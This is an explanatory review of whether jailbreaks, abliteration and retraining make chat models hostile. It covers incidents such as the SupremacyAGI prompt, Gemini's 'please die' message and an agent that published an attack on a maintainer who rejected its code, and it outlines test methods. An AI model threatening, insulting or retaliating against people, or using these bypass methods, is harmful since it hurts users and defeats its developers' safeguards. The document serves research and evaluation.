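# Persona and tone changes in language models after safety bypasses

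## What is a safety bypass, and what could it change besides refusals?

A safety bypass is anything that makes a chat model answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. In the later stages of training, chat models (the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) learn which requests to refuse and what tone to use. The result is usually a polite, even-tempered assistant that declines to help with a poison or a forged document. Because the same stages of training produce both the refusals and the tone, removing the refusals might also change the tone. The change of most interest is hostility, where a model insults or threatens the user, or gives them worse help out of apparent spite.

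### How a chat model gets its manner

Every chat model starts as a base model, which its developer trains on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* compares a base model to a supercharged autocomplete with no default personality. Given a question about the capital of France, it may go on to ask about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the internet. If the same question appears in a script between a user and an assistant, the model supplies the assistant's line. A base model will also explain how to make illegal drugs if the preceding text leads that way. Developers train the model to refuse such requests at a later stage.

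In late 2021 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proposed that the assistant in such scripts should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". A few months later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, showed how to build one. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI first trained a model on chats that people had written, then hired 40 contractors to rank the model's replies against guidelines for the assistant, and used the rankings to reward replies that fitted the role. Because such rankings can favour courtesy and caution at once, the two may become linked in the finished model, though we can't tell from the procedure alone whether they do.

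That first assistant character had little detail, and developers have added more since. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) defines character training as training traits, values and manner into a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Little of this work is public. Anthropic's *persona selection model* confirms that the company trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically, but describes human-like behaviour in general as a default that developers do not have to instil.

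A persona is the character that a model's replies imply, with traits that hold across topics. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a base model resembles an author who can write many such characters, and that later training refines one of them, "the Assistant", which becomes the default.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three models. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it writes. They then subtracted the average activity for the roles from the activity of the default assistant. The result was a direction, the Assistant Axis, which measures how close a model is to its default assistant character. Roles such as evaluator and consultant are near the assistant end, while bard and ghost are near the other.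 When the team pushed two base models toward the assistant end, the models wrote more often from the point of view of therapists, consultants and similar helpers. The assistant therefore seems to get much of its manner from helpful people in the original training text. Lu and colleagues conclude that later training moves a model toward this character but "only loosely tethers" it there.

### Three routes around a refusal

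A jailbreak works through the prompt alone. The user words a request, or builds a conversation around it, so that the model answers when it would otherwise refuse. In one early type, users asked ChatGPT to play a character who ignored its rules. A jailbreak does not change the model's weights, and its effect does not carry over to a new conversation.

Abliteration edits a model's weights to suppress the refusal direction, the pattern of internal activity that differs most between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. Further training also changes the weights, but gradually, by showing the model examples of compliance or rewarding it for complying until its refusals fade. Abliteration requires a copy of the weights, but people can also do further training through a developer's service for customising a model.

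Developers sometimes also train a helpful-only model to follow instructions, without refusal training. It is a useful comparison for a model whose refusals were removed, because it shows how an assistant speaks when it never had them.

It is harder to tell what caused a change in tone when the bypass is a prompt than when it alters the model's weights. A jailbreak prompt stays in the model's context and may affect the tone of every later reply. With an abliterated or retrained model, a researcher can ask a plain question, which rules out the prompt as the cause of a rude answer.

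### Compliance, tone, persona and attitude toward the user

People who report that a bypassed model "turned nasty" may mean any of four things. Suppose an employee asks a chat model for a fake doctor's note. The replies below are invented.

| What can change | Meaning | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Whether the model does what the user asked | "Note below. Fill in the date." (It complies, coldly.) |
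| Tone | The wording of a reply: warm or cold, polite or rude, hedged or confident | "I'm so sorry, what a week. I can't write a false note, but I'd love to help you ask for a day off." (It refuses, warmly.) |
| Persona | The character that the replies imply, across topics | "Arr, no forged papers leave this ship." (It refuses as a pirate, and would discuss pasta as one.) |
| Attitude toward the user | Goodwill or ill will toward the person, in words or in the quality of the help | "Happy to! Do add the clinic's real number, so your boss can ring and check." (It complies cheerfully and sets the user up to be caught.) |

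OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, treats compliance and tone separately. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that safety limits are hard rules, while tone is a default that users can adjust. It adds that personality and safety boundaries often require different training techniques. OpenAI's outline of the Model Spec puts the reasons to refuse in one chapter and the warm default style in another. These sources describe the intended design, and a trained model may not separate compliance from tone internally.

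Experiments show that a model's tone can change while it still refuses requests. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained each of three models into 11 separate personas. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, flatly refused. The trained versions also refused, but a sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger, a caring one suggested healthier approaches, and a poetic one talked about rivers carving stone.

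For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the model's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same, and trained five models on the result. The warm models refused harmful requests at rates similar to the originals, but their chance of giving a wrong answer to factual and medical questions was about 7 percentage points higher on average. Two models that the team trained toward a cold style on the same conversations did about as well as the originals or better. Friendly wording is therefore no substitute for treating the user well.

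Maiya and colleagues designed one of their 11 personas, the "misaligned" character, to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice, so a count of insults would miss that malice.

Both studies changed the tone and then checked the refusals. A bypass removes the refusals instead, and it does not follow from these studies that the tone will stay the same.

### Instructed and unprompted hostility

OpenAI's Model Spec has a default against abuse, but according to OpenAI, a user who asks a chatbot to roast them should generally get the roast. Such insults are instructed hostility, which is hostile wording that the prompt asked for or scripted. They are evidence that the model follows instructions. Unprompted hostility is hostile wording in reply to a neutral message, with nothing in the context that calls for it. Only this kind is evidence of a model's disposition, its tendency to behave a certain way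 when nobody has asked for it.

What a model learns from training can depend on what the prompts request. A model trained to slip security flaws into code can go on to express a wish to harm people. This is an instance of emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example. The broad change does not appear if the training prompts openly ask for flawed code. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by what each example implies about the character writing the code. Writing flawed code on request fits a helpful assistant, while writing flawed code that nobody wanted fits a malicious one. They compare the requested case to a child who learns acting by playing a bully in a school play.

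The same reasoning applies to rude replies, which can mislead anyone testing a bypass. A model that has lost its refusals may agree more readily to write abuse, so its output may contain more hostile text even if its disposition hasn't changed. To count a reply as unprompted, a tester has to check the whole context rather than only the last user message, including any role that a jailbreak assigned and any hidden instructions from the product's operator.

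### Four accounts and what they predict

The clean test is to ask a model the same neutral question, such as how long to boil an egg, before and after a bypass. Four accounts of what a bypass does lead to different predictions.

On the refusal-only account, the bypass removes refusals and changes nothing else. The egg question should get the same answer in the same voice, whichever route someone used. This account is consistent with OpenAI's design, which treats tone and safety separately, and with the finding that warmer models kept refusing. But Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found a connection between persona and refusal in two small models. The internal directions for refusal and for a "compliant" persona were nearly at right angles, yet pushing one model toward that persona cut its refusal rate from 97% to 2%. If persona can control whether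 a model refuses, persona and refusal are less independent than the refusal-only account implies.

According to the released-hostility account, training suppresses a hostile disposition beneath the assistant's politeness, and a bypass releases it. This is the boldest of the four accounts because it predicts that hostility should rise on neutral questions in every model and with every bypass method.

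The "masked shoggoth" is a popular image of a language model as an alien creature wearing the assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues contrast this with an "operating system" view, in which the underlying model runs characters but has no aims of its own. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a chat, it treated the request as part of a programming file and continued the file. No coherent second agent appeared, which Marks and colleagues count as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view.

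A different experiment complicates matters because the assistant's preferences affected text outside its own lines. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the *user's* side of a conversation, in which a coin toss would decide between a probability problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model wrote the outcome leading to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, the base version typically showed no preference. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle much either way. The preference was for the harmless task, though, and even a real shoggoth would have goals foreign to us but not necessarily ill will toward the user.

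Lu and colleagues give another reason to doubt that models share a common core of malice. When they pushed three models away from the assistant character and asked them who they were, the models gave themselves human or invented names. Two of the three wrote mystical, theatrical prose when pushed furthest.

According to the role account, a model takes on whatever character the prompt or training data implies, and its tone follows. A jailbreak that casts the model as a villain should make it answer like a villain, and one that casts it as a kindly expert should make it answer kindly. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B different roles and asked it harmful questions. A role's distance from the assistant character predicted harmful answers only moderately. The particular role also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant,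 but the demon gave more harmful replies. The study measured how harmful the answers were, so it remains to be shown whether rudeness to the user follows the same pattern.

According to the damage account, changing a model to remove one behaviour may accidentally disturb others, which researchers call an off-target effect. One model might then give a curt reply to the egg question and another a gushing or muddled one, with no consistent shift toward hostility.

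Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, removed refusals from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three ways: abliteration, training the models to imitate harmful answers, and training them with rewards for harmful answers. All three methods brought harmful compliance close to the maximum score, but their side effects differed widely. Imitation cut Llama's score on a set of science questions from 51.8% to 32.5%, while abliteration left it at 52.2%. Imitation also shifted the models' answers to personality questionnaires the most. Which of the other two methods shifted them more depended on the model family. Reward training moved Llama's scores on "dark triad" questionnaires (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness) more noticeably, but kept Qwen close to its original on general personality inventories. Questionnaires are weak evidence about conduct, however.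 Earlier work cited by Maiya and colleagues found only a weak correlation between what models report about themselves and how people perceive them.

Broken down by route, the forecasts for a neutral question look like this:

| Account | After a jailbreak | After abliteration | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-only | Same tone | Same tone | Same tone |
| Released hostility | More hostile, in every model | More hostile, in every model | More hostile, in every model |
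| Role | Tone of the role in the prompt | Little change, since the edit implies no role | Tone of the character that the examples imply |
| Damage | Little change, unless the prompt itself garbles the reply | Shifts that vary by model | Shifts that vary by model, perhaps larger |

A single hostile chatbot is compatible with three of the four rows, so one alarming transcript is weak evidence for any of them. Abliteration is the best way to test the accounts against each other, because it removes refusals without giving the model a role to play. If several abliterated models stayed civil when asked about eggs, that would be strong evidence against released hostility. If they all turned hostile, the result could not easily be explained by role-play, and damage would explain it only if it happened to push every model in the same direction.

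## What do the well-known reports of hostile chatbots show?

### Bing, February 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a new Bing search engine with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, saw screenshots from people testing its limits and started his own conversation with it on Valentine's Day. It lasted about two hours and 10,000 words, as he recalled in The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023). The chatbot called itself Sydney, a code name its developers had used. According to Understanding AI, it also wrote that it wanted to hack other computers and encouraged Roose to leave his wife. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes its declaration of love for him.

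The Times published the whole transcript, so readers could see what led up to this. A summary on the humour site Cheezburger, *Bing's new OpenAI-powered chatbot gaslighted, threatened and tried to seduce its users*, puts the declaration of love after a passage in which the chatbot imagined the destructive things it would do without rules. When Roose later asked for advice about a rake, the chatbot made some suggestions and went straight back to its love for him. Although the question was neutral, the reply does not count as unprompted because of the conversation that came before it. In *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, McGregor (2023) read the conversation as improvisation, which fits the role account.

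Bing was more possessive than hostile with Roose, but it insulted other testers. Fortune (2023) reported that Bing told testers the year was 2022 and, when they tried to correct it, said they should "change their attitude". This argument started without a known bypass. According to Tech Report's *DPD’s AI Chatbot Goes Rouge*, Bing called one user who had asked about showings of the new Avatar film "unreasonable and stubborn". A draft encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, *Sydney Bing Wikipedia article*, lists a threat to blackmail and ruin the philosophy professor Seth Lazar, and an accusation that an Associated Press reporter had committed a murder in the 1990s.

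Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* gave two causes. The model could lose track of which question it was answering in sessions of 15 or more questions, and it tended to reflect the tone of the user's requests. Microsoft added that this took "a lot of prompting", so most people would not run into it. That explanation fits a two-hour conversation about life without rules better than a question about film times. Microsoft then limited conversations to six turns, which addressed their length but not the model's tendency to reflect the user's tone.

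### Copilot, February 2024

A year later, a prompt spread on Reddit and X that addressed Microsoft's Copilot chatbot as a tyrant called SupremacyAGI. Copilot answered in that role, and a typical reply included "I am your superior and your master". Understanding AI reports that users who pushed back soon received threats of torture and death. Neowin's *People have found text prompts* noted that other people got similar messages with the same prompt. The IBTimes UK reporter's own conversations, described in *Users Report Terrifying Responses from Microsoft's Copilot, Raising Alarm Bells*, did not match these accounts. Microsoft called the behaviour "an exploit, not a feature", according to *Microsoft Copilot has alternate ‘god-like’ persona*, and patched it within days.

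Microsoft therefore counted this as a bypass. It is an unusual one because the users wanted to see the character rather than get forbidden information. The hostility was instructed, since the prompt described a master and the model wrote a master's lines.

Two other Copilot conversations from that month are harder to classify. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes both. In one, a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked Copilot to avoid emojis because they would cause "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, did it three more times, and then wrote that it did not care whether the user lived or died. In the other, Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked whether he should end his life. Copilot first encouraged him to live, then suggested that he might have nothing to live for, and ended with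 a devil emoji.

Microsoft said that the disturbing replies came from a small number of prompts that people had "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems". Fraser denied using any trick. The emoji request does look like a test of the chatbot, but it did not ask Copilot to play a villain or drop its rules. On the role account, the first emoji may have created the villain. From then on, the conversation contained an assistant that had hurt someone after a warning, and the model may have continued in that character. This is a guess that would need experimental support.

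### Gemini, November 2024

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's Gemini for homework on the challenges ageing adults face. Gemini replied with a message that began "This is for you, human", called him a waste of time and resources, and ended by asking him to die. Reddy told CBS News (*Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*) that he had done nothing to provoke it. Some people on discussion forums suspected a hidden trick, and Google did not answer specific questions about whether a user could manipulate Gemini into such a reply.

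Gemini's threat to a user seeking homework help is better documented than most such stories. AI Incident Database's *Incident 845* links to the conversation on Google's site, so the case does not rest on a screenshot. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* describes the threat as irrelevant to the prompt.

Google told CBS News that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", that this response broke its policies, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. This statement describes the output but does not explain its cause. The message was grammatical and aimed at its reader, so "non-sensical" can only mean unrelated to the homework.

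The evidence that others reproduced it is weak. PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm* collected posts from people on X who had continued the conversation and received more messages like it. One of them claimed that it happened "pretty often" when the user's message ended in a stray space, and that waiting or switching accounts made it stop. PPC Land treats these posts as independent verification, but its description is inconsistent. It says in one place that all three of Gemini's draft replies contained harmful content, and in another that the third offered crisis resources. Continuing the conversation is also not a fresh test, because "Please die" is already in it and makes similar replies more likely. If the stray space did matter, that would suggest a fault in how the system handled its input rather than a suppressed dislike of the user,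 which should not depend on a space.

### Grok, July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks there and called itself "MechaHitler". KEYT, a California broadcaster, reported that the posts were responses to user prompts. xAI froze Grok's account on X, though people could still talk to it privately.

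According to xAI, Grok's hostile behavior began with a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, which brought outdated instructions back into its system prompt, the hidden text that an operator places ahead of every conversation. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI removed the old code and began publishing Grok's new system prompt.

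Musk gave other explanations. On July 9 he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which puts part of the blame on users. Three days later, in a post that Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces, he said he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. The company had officially said that the underlying model was not the cause. Both explanations could be partly right, since the instructions may have made Grok match its surroundings while its training determined what it wrote when it did. In either case the change came from the operator, and no user had to bypass anything first.

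### Yuanbao and a coding agent, 2026

In January 2026, a user asked Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, to debug and change some code. The chatbot answered "Get lost" and called one request "dumb". The Star's *It’s HAL out there* (2026) reported that this happened twice within two hours and that the user posted screenshots and a screen recording. TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) mentions recordings from multiple users. Tencent checked its logs. In a statement quoted by EyeShenzhen (2026), the company said that the user "did nothing wrong to trigger this response" and that no employee had written it. Tencent attributed the insults to a rare malfunction.

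A second case followed within weeks, when a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a New Year picture and requested several changes. The resulting picture had an obscenity about his mother in place of the greeting. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) reports that Tencent blamed abnormal output in conversations with many turns. Microsoft had said something similar about Bing three years earlier. Both users had asked for repeated corrections, but two cases are too few to tell whether that matters.

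The January case is unusually strong because Tencent checked its logs and said the user was not at fault, even though it had an incentive to blame the user. Tencent called the incident a "rare malfunction" but explained the mechanism no more than Google did.

The other notable case of 2026 involved MJ Rathbun, an agent (a model that works through tools with little supervision). It offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used software library. After the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent published an attack of about 1,100 words on him. Shambaugh's account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces the plain-English file that set out the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh saw no sign of a conventional jailbreak.

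The operator, who remains anonymous, claims that he neither started the attack nor read it before it appeared, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*. In the copy of his account held by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

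### Which of these were bypasses?

| Case | Did a bypass come first? | Whom did the hostility target? | Did others see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing and Roose | Arguably: it had been imagining life without rules | Mostly nobody; it declared love | Other testers got strange replies in other conversations |
| Bing on the date | None known | The user | Yes, several testers |
| Copilot as SupremacyAGI | Yes | The user | Yes, with the same prompt |
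| Copilot, emoji and suicide conversations | Disputed | The user | No clear case |
| Gemini | None known | The user | Claimed on X, weakly documented |
| Grok | No, the operator's instructions changed | Mostly other people | Yes, in a series of public posts |
| Yuanbao | No, according to Tencent's logs | The user | Yes, several users |
| MJ Rathbun | None found | Someone who had rejected its code | No, a single incident |

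The only undisputed bypass in the table is the SupremacyAGI prompt, which also scripted the hostility. The best candidates for unprompted hostility, Gemini and Yuanbao, involved no known bypass. These cases give very little support to the idea that removing a model's refusals releases hostility, but they don't refute it, because none includes a comparison of the model before and after a bypass.

### What a report needs before it counts as evidence

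Readers need the full transcript to interpret a report of a hostile chatbot. In March 2026, screenshots circulated in which Anthropic's Claude agreed that it would kill the user to obtain a physical body. NDTV's *Elon Musk Responds To Viral Claude AI Chat, Calls Conversation "Troubling"* quotes the user's question, which opens with "So I'll ask you again" and so implies earlier messages. The user then demanded a yes or a no without explanation. The earlier messages could have set up a game or a hypothetical, and a forced one-word answer removes any qualification. In another case, the context explains the chatbot's behavior. The delivery firm DPD's chatbot swore and called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world, but Tech Report shows that the customer had asked it to swear and to exaggerate its hatred of the company.

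Screenshots can also be fake. Business Today's *Google Gemini’s KFC conversation takes an awkward turn* examines a post with 14.7 million views in which Gemini appeared to threaten a user who had mentioned ChatGPT. Nobody had authenticated the post, and Google had not commented. When Business Today asked Gemini about it, the response described the post as a staged meme and included a denial that Gemini would produce such a reply. As the outlet points out, this proves nothing. Reddit users had also asked Gemini and ChatGPT to explain the earlier "Please die" message. A chatbot in a new conversation has no access to what happened inside the model during the old one, so it generates its explanation without that information.

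The model version matters because one product can run several models. Yuanbao has offered DeepSeek's R1 alongside Tencent's own Hunyuan, and the news reports do not identify which one wrote the insults. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers. Companies also patch their products quickly, so a reporter who tries the same prompt a week later may be testing a changed product.

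A report of a hostile chatbot should include the system prompt as well as the conversation. Someone who saw only a user's post and Grok's reply in July 2025 could easily have blamed the model or the user, but xAI attributed the behavior to a block of text that appeared in neither the post nor the reply.

Repeated sampling means running the same conversation many times. Chat products usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce a friendly answer 99 times and a nasty one once. If a hostile reply returns in 30 runs out of 100, something in that conversation is producing it. If it never returns, it may still be possible but rare. After *n* runs without a hostile reply, the true rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below about 3/*n*, so a hundred clean runs rule out rates above roughly 3%. Ruling out rates above one in ten million would take about 30 million clean runs.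 The few conversations a reporter can have in an afternoon, like those at IBTimes UK, therefore cannot show that other people's screenshots are fake.

Finally, almost no anecdote includes the number of conversations in which the chatbot did not turn hostile, which is needed to calculate how often hostility occurs.

### The arithmetic of selection

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that each has one conversation a week and that a fault produces a hostile reply in one conversation out of every ten million. The expected number of hostile replies is the number of conversations multiplied by the rate:

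1,200,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 120 a week

If everyone affected posted a screenshot, that would be about 120 a week, or more than 6,000 a year. A person who saw a few of them might well conclude that the chatbot was becoming hostile to its users, although only one conversation in ten million had gone wrong. Yuanbao is smaller, but The Star reports that tens of millions of people use it each day. With 20 million daily conversations, the same fault would affect two people a day.

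The fault rate can't be calculated from the number of screenshots in circulation, because that number also depends on how many conversations took place, how many of the people affected posted, and how many screenshots are hoaxes. Even without hoaxes, 12 screenshots in a week could come from a fault that occurs in one in ten million conversations and is shared by a tenth of the people affected, or from one that occurs in one in a hundred million and is shared by all of them.

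Selection can also distort the comparison between bypassed and ordinary conversations. In an invented example, if 1% of the 1.2 billion conversations, or 12 million, involved a bypass, and a bypass made hostility ten times as likely, those conversations would produce 12 hostile replies a week and the ordinary ones about 119. More than nine in ten hostile replies would come from conversations without a bypass, so the bypass would look harmless despite its tenfold effect.

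Now suppose that a bypass has no effect. The 12 million bypassed conversations would produce about one hostile reply a week, and the rest would produce the same 119. But people who try to break a chatbot tend to want something to post. If all of them shared their hostile replies and only one ordinary user in a hundred did, each group would supply about half of the screenshots. Bypasses would then look very dangerous, because only 1% of conversations are bypassed.

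Larger collections of anecdotes have the same weakness. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, gathered nearly 700 incidents in which AI systems appeared to deceive or disobey their users, drawn from posts on X between October 2025 and March 2026. Common Dreams' *'Caught Red-Handed'* reports that such behaviour had become nearly five times as frequent since October. A count of posts can grow that much because systems behave worse, because more people use agents, or because the subject has become popular on X. A researcher would need the number of uneventful sessions in each month to separate these explanations.

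One authentic transcript is still enough to prove that a behaviour is possible. Reddy's conversation shows that Gemini, as it stood in November 2024, could tell a student to die, and Tencent's logs show that Yuanbao could insult a user. Good anecdotes also help researchers decide what to test. A researcher could replay the Gemini conversation thousands of times with and without the stray space, or ask a model the same neutral question at turn 3 and at turn 16 to check Microsoft's explanation of Bing. Researchers need controlled comparisons like these to establish how often a behaviour occurs and what causes it.

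## How can a change of tone be tested?

Researchers can ask the same model the same questions with and without a bypass, and collect enough replies to estimate how often hostility occurs. The anecdotes lacked both this comparison and the number of replies needed for an estimate.

### Comparing a model with itself

The researcher makes a second version of a model that differs from the original only in the bypass. Both versions need the same system prompt, the same temperature (how randomly a model picks its words) and the same chat template (the formatting that separates the user's words from the model's). This is worth checking because one study of abliterated models encountered a faulty template and mismatched model files. The researcher then confirms that the bypass works on a separate set of requests that the original refuses.

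The tone test should use neutral questions that both the original model and the bypassed version answer. If the original politely declines a question about a poison and the bypassed version answers it bluntly, the replies differ in content as well as tone, and nobody can tell which difference affected the score.

Refusals can also distort a comparison by removing replies from it. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked an open model from OpenAI to divide points between two groups of people. In one condition, the model refused 23.8% of the time when the prompt gave it no personality, but only about 2% of the time when a sentence described it as agreeable or as disagreeable. Because refusals removed many more answers in the first case, comparing the answers that remained could mislead. Bose nearly missed the refusals because the software recorded them as unreadable output.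 They contained curly apostrophes, while the software's list of refusal phrases used straight ones.

The prompts should also cover many subjects. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built EMERGE, a test of emergent misalignment that gives models 3,202 items, covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, before and after training. They trained eight models on each of 13 datasets. After training on two of the datasets, the models gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that researchers in this field often use, but EMERGE showed more discrimination after one and more deception after the other. A tone test can use the same before-and-after design, but not all of the prompts, because many of them test for harmful content.

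Each version should answer each prompt several times. Domingues and colleagues took ten answers to each open-ended prompt.

Longer conversations need an extra step, because a rude reply can provoke the user and change the rest of the conversation. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) dealt with this in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* by replaying 100 scripts, each with 100 prewritten user messages, to three models under default, sarcastic and cold instructions. Differences between the replies could then come only from the instructions and chance. However, a scripted user doesn't react to insults. The sarcasm also faded in two of the three models, with scores for negative emotion falling by almost 3 points on a 7-point scale over the conversation, so a fair comparison uses replies from the same turn.

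Finally, someone mixes the replies from both versions and removes any labels, so that the scorers are not told which version wrote each reply. For a jailbreak, this means hiding the jailbreak prompt too. The scorers judge the wording first, and a second check of the full context then determines whether a hostile reply was instructed or unprompted. Blinding can still fail if one version has a recognisable style, and a simple way to test for this is to ask the scorers to guess the version.

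### A control for each route

Long prompts, edits and further training can all affect a model's tone even when its refusals stay the same, so a difference in tone between the two versions does not show that losing the refusals caused it. A test of each bypass method therefore needs a third version of the model, which goes through a similar change but keeps its refusals.

Suppose that 0.1% of the original model's replies are hostile, compared with 0.4% of the control version's and 0.5% of the bypassed model's. Hostility is five times as common after the bypass, but most of the increase comes from the disturbance. Only 0.1 percentage points of it could come from the loss of refusals.

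For a jailbreak, the control is a harmless prompt of equal length and similar style. If the jailbreak is a long story that casts the model as a rebel, the control might be an equally long story that casts it as a lighthouse keeper. A second control could cast the model as a rebel without asking it to break any rules. If the model's replies are just as hostile under this control as under the jailbreak, the result supports the role account, because the character alone was enough to change the tone.

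For abliteration, the control is an equally large edit to the weights in a random direction. If damage to the model causes the change of tone, random edits should disturb the tone about as much as removing the refusal direction does. The researcher should try several random directions, since any one might happen to affect something important. Edits of equal size may also do unequal damage, so the researcher should run the same tests of general ability on each version of the model.

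In tests of further training, the control is a copy of the model trained for equally long on harmless data. Domingues and colleagues had such a control for 12 of their 13 datasets. Each control used the same prompts, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training), but replaced the bad answers with good ones. The controls hardly changed, so further training by itself did not explain the misalignment.

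The harmless examples must also resemble the others in length and form. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, the misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to stay aligned when the risky advice returned. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the two sets similar in length, returning to risky advice misaligned the model again.

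Training is also partly random, so one trained copy is a sample of one. Ten thousand replies from it give a precise estimate for that copy but little evidence of what repeating the training would produce. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset once, and they note that their error margins exclude this variation. A study of a training-based bypass should repeat the training several times.

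### Human raters and model judges

Human judgment is the natural standard for tone, since the question is whether a person would find a reply hostile. People agree more about some qualities than others. In the study by Reani and colleagues, five people rated 36 replies. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their agreement was 0.92 for negative emotion and 0.94 for inappropriate communication, but 0.59 for how human the model seemed. However, a third of the replies came from models told to be sarcastic, which probably made rudeness easy to spot.

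Raters agreed less about more ordinary replies. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 people rate replies for five traits, including caution and wordiness. Their agreement about individual replies ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 on a similar scale. A tone study therefore needs several raters per reply and should report how often they disagreed.

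People cannot read tens of thousands of replies, so most large studies use a model judge, a second language model that scores replies against a written rubric. In Reani and colleagues' study, the judge's scores correlated strongly with average human ratings for negative emotion (0.91) and empathic language (0.97), but much less for human-likeness (0.54). Strong agreement on one quality doesn't guarantee it on another, so a judge of hostility needs to be checked separately against human ratings.

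The rubric should list observable behaviours, such as insults, threats or contempt for the user. Domingues and colleagues score each behaviour against a separate rubric because asking whether a reply is generally "misaligned" is vague. A tone study should also score the quality of the help separately, or it will miss a cheerful reply that sets the user up to fail. It can use a graded scale, like the impoliteness score in research on rude users, to detect a shift from warm to curt that wouldn't show up in a count of hostile replies.

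Many judges give a score from 0 to 100, and the researcher then chooses a cut-off below which a reply counts as bad. That choice can greatly change the size of an effect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that raising the cut-off from 20 to 40, without rescoring anything, increased the average fall in misalignment after a particular kind of training from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points. Misalignment fell in at least 96% of runs at every cut-off, so the direction of the effect depended much less on the cut-off than its size did.

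Judges can also disagree about how many replies are bad even when they rank them alike. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) used three models to score the same replies. Scores from GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each had a correlation of about 0.95 with GPT-4o's. When the researchers converted the scores to yes-or-no labels, GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement was 0.90 with GPT-5.6 Luna but only 0.76 with Gemini, which labelled fewer replies as misaligned. Hostility rates are therefore hard to compare between studies that used different judges.

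### Cheaper measures

Researchers can count insults, apologies or exclamation marks, which is fast and easy for others to repeat. But a programming answer may tell the user to "kill" a process, and a contemptuous reply may contain no rude words. Contreras compared a list of refusal phrases, meant to measure caution, with human ratings. Models whose replies contained more of the phrases tended to be rated *less* cautious (a correlation of −0.42), so Contreras left the list out of the interpretation. Any list of hostile words also needs to be checked against human ratings.

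A toxicity classifier is a program trained to score text for abuse, and it can detect some abuse that a word list would miss. Rao and colleagues remark in passing that these classifiers are largely uncalibrated, so a score of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance that people would call the text toxic. A classifier trained mostly on open abuse may also score polite sneers inaccurately. Classifiers are therefore more useful for finding replies that people should read than for estimating how often abuse occurs.

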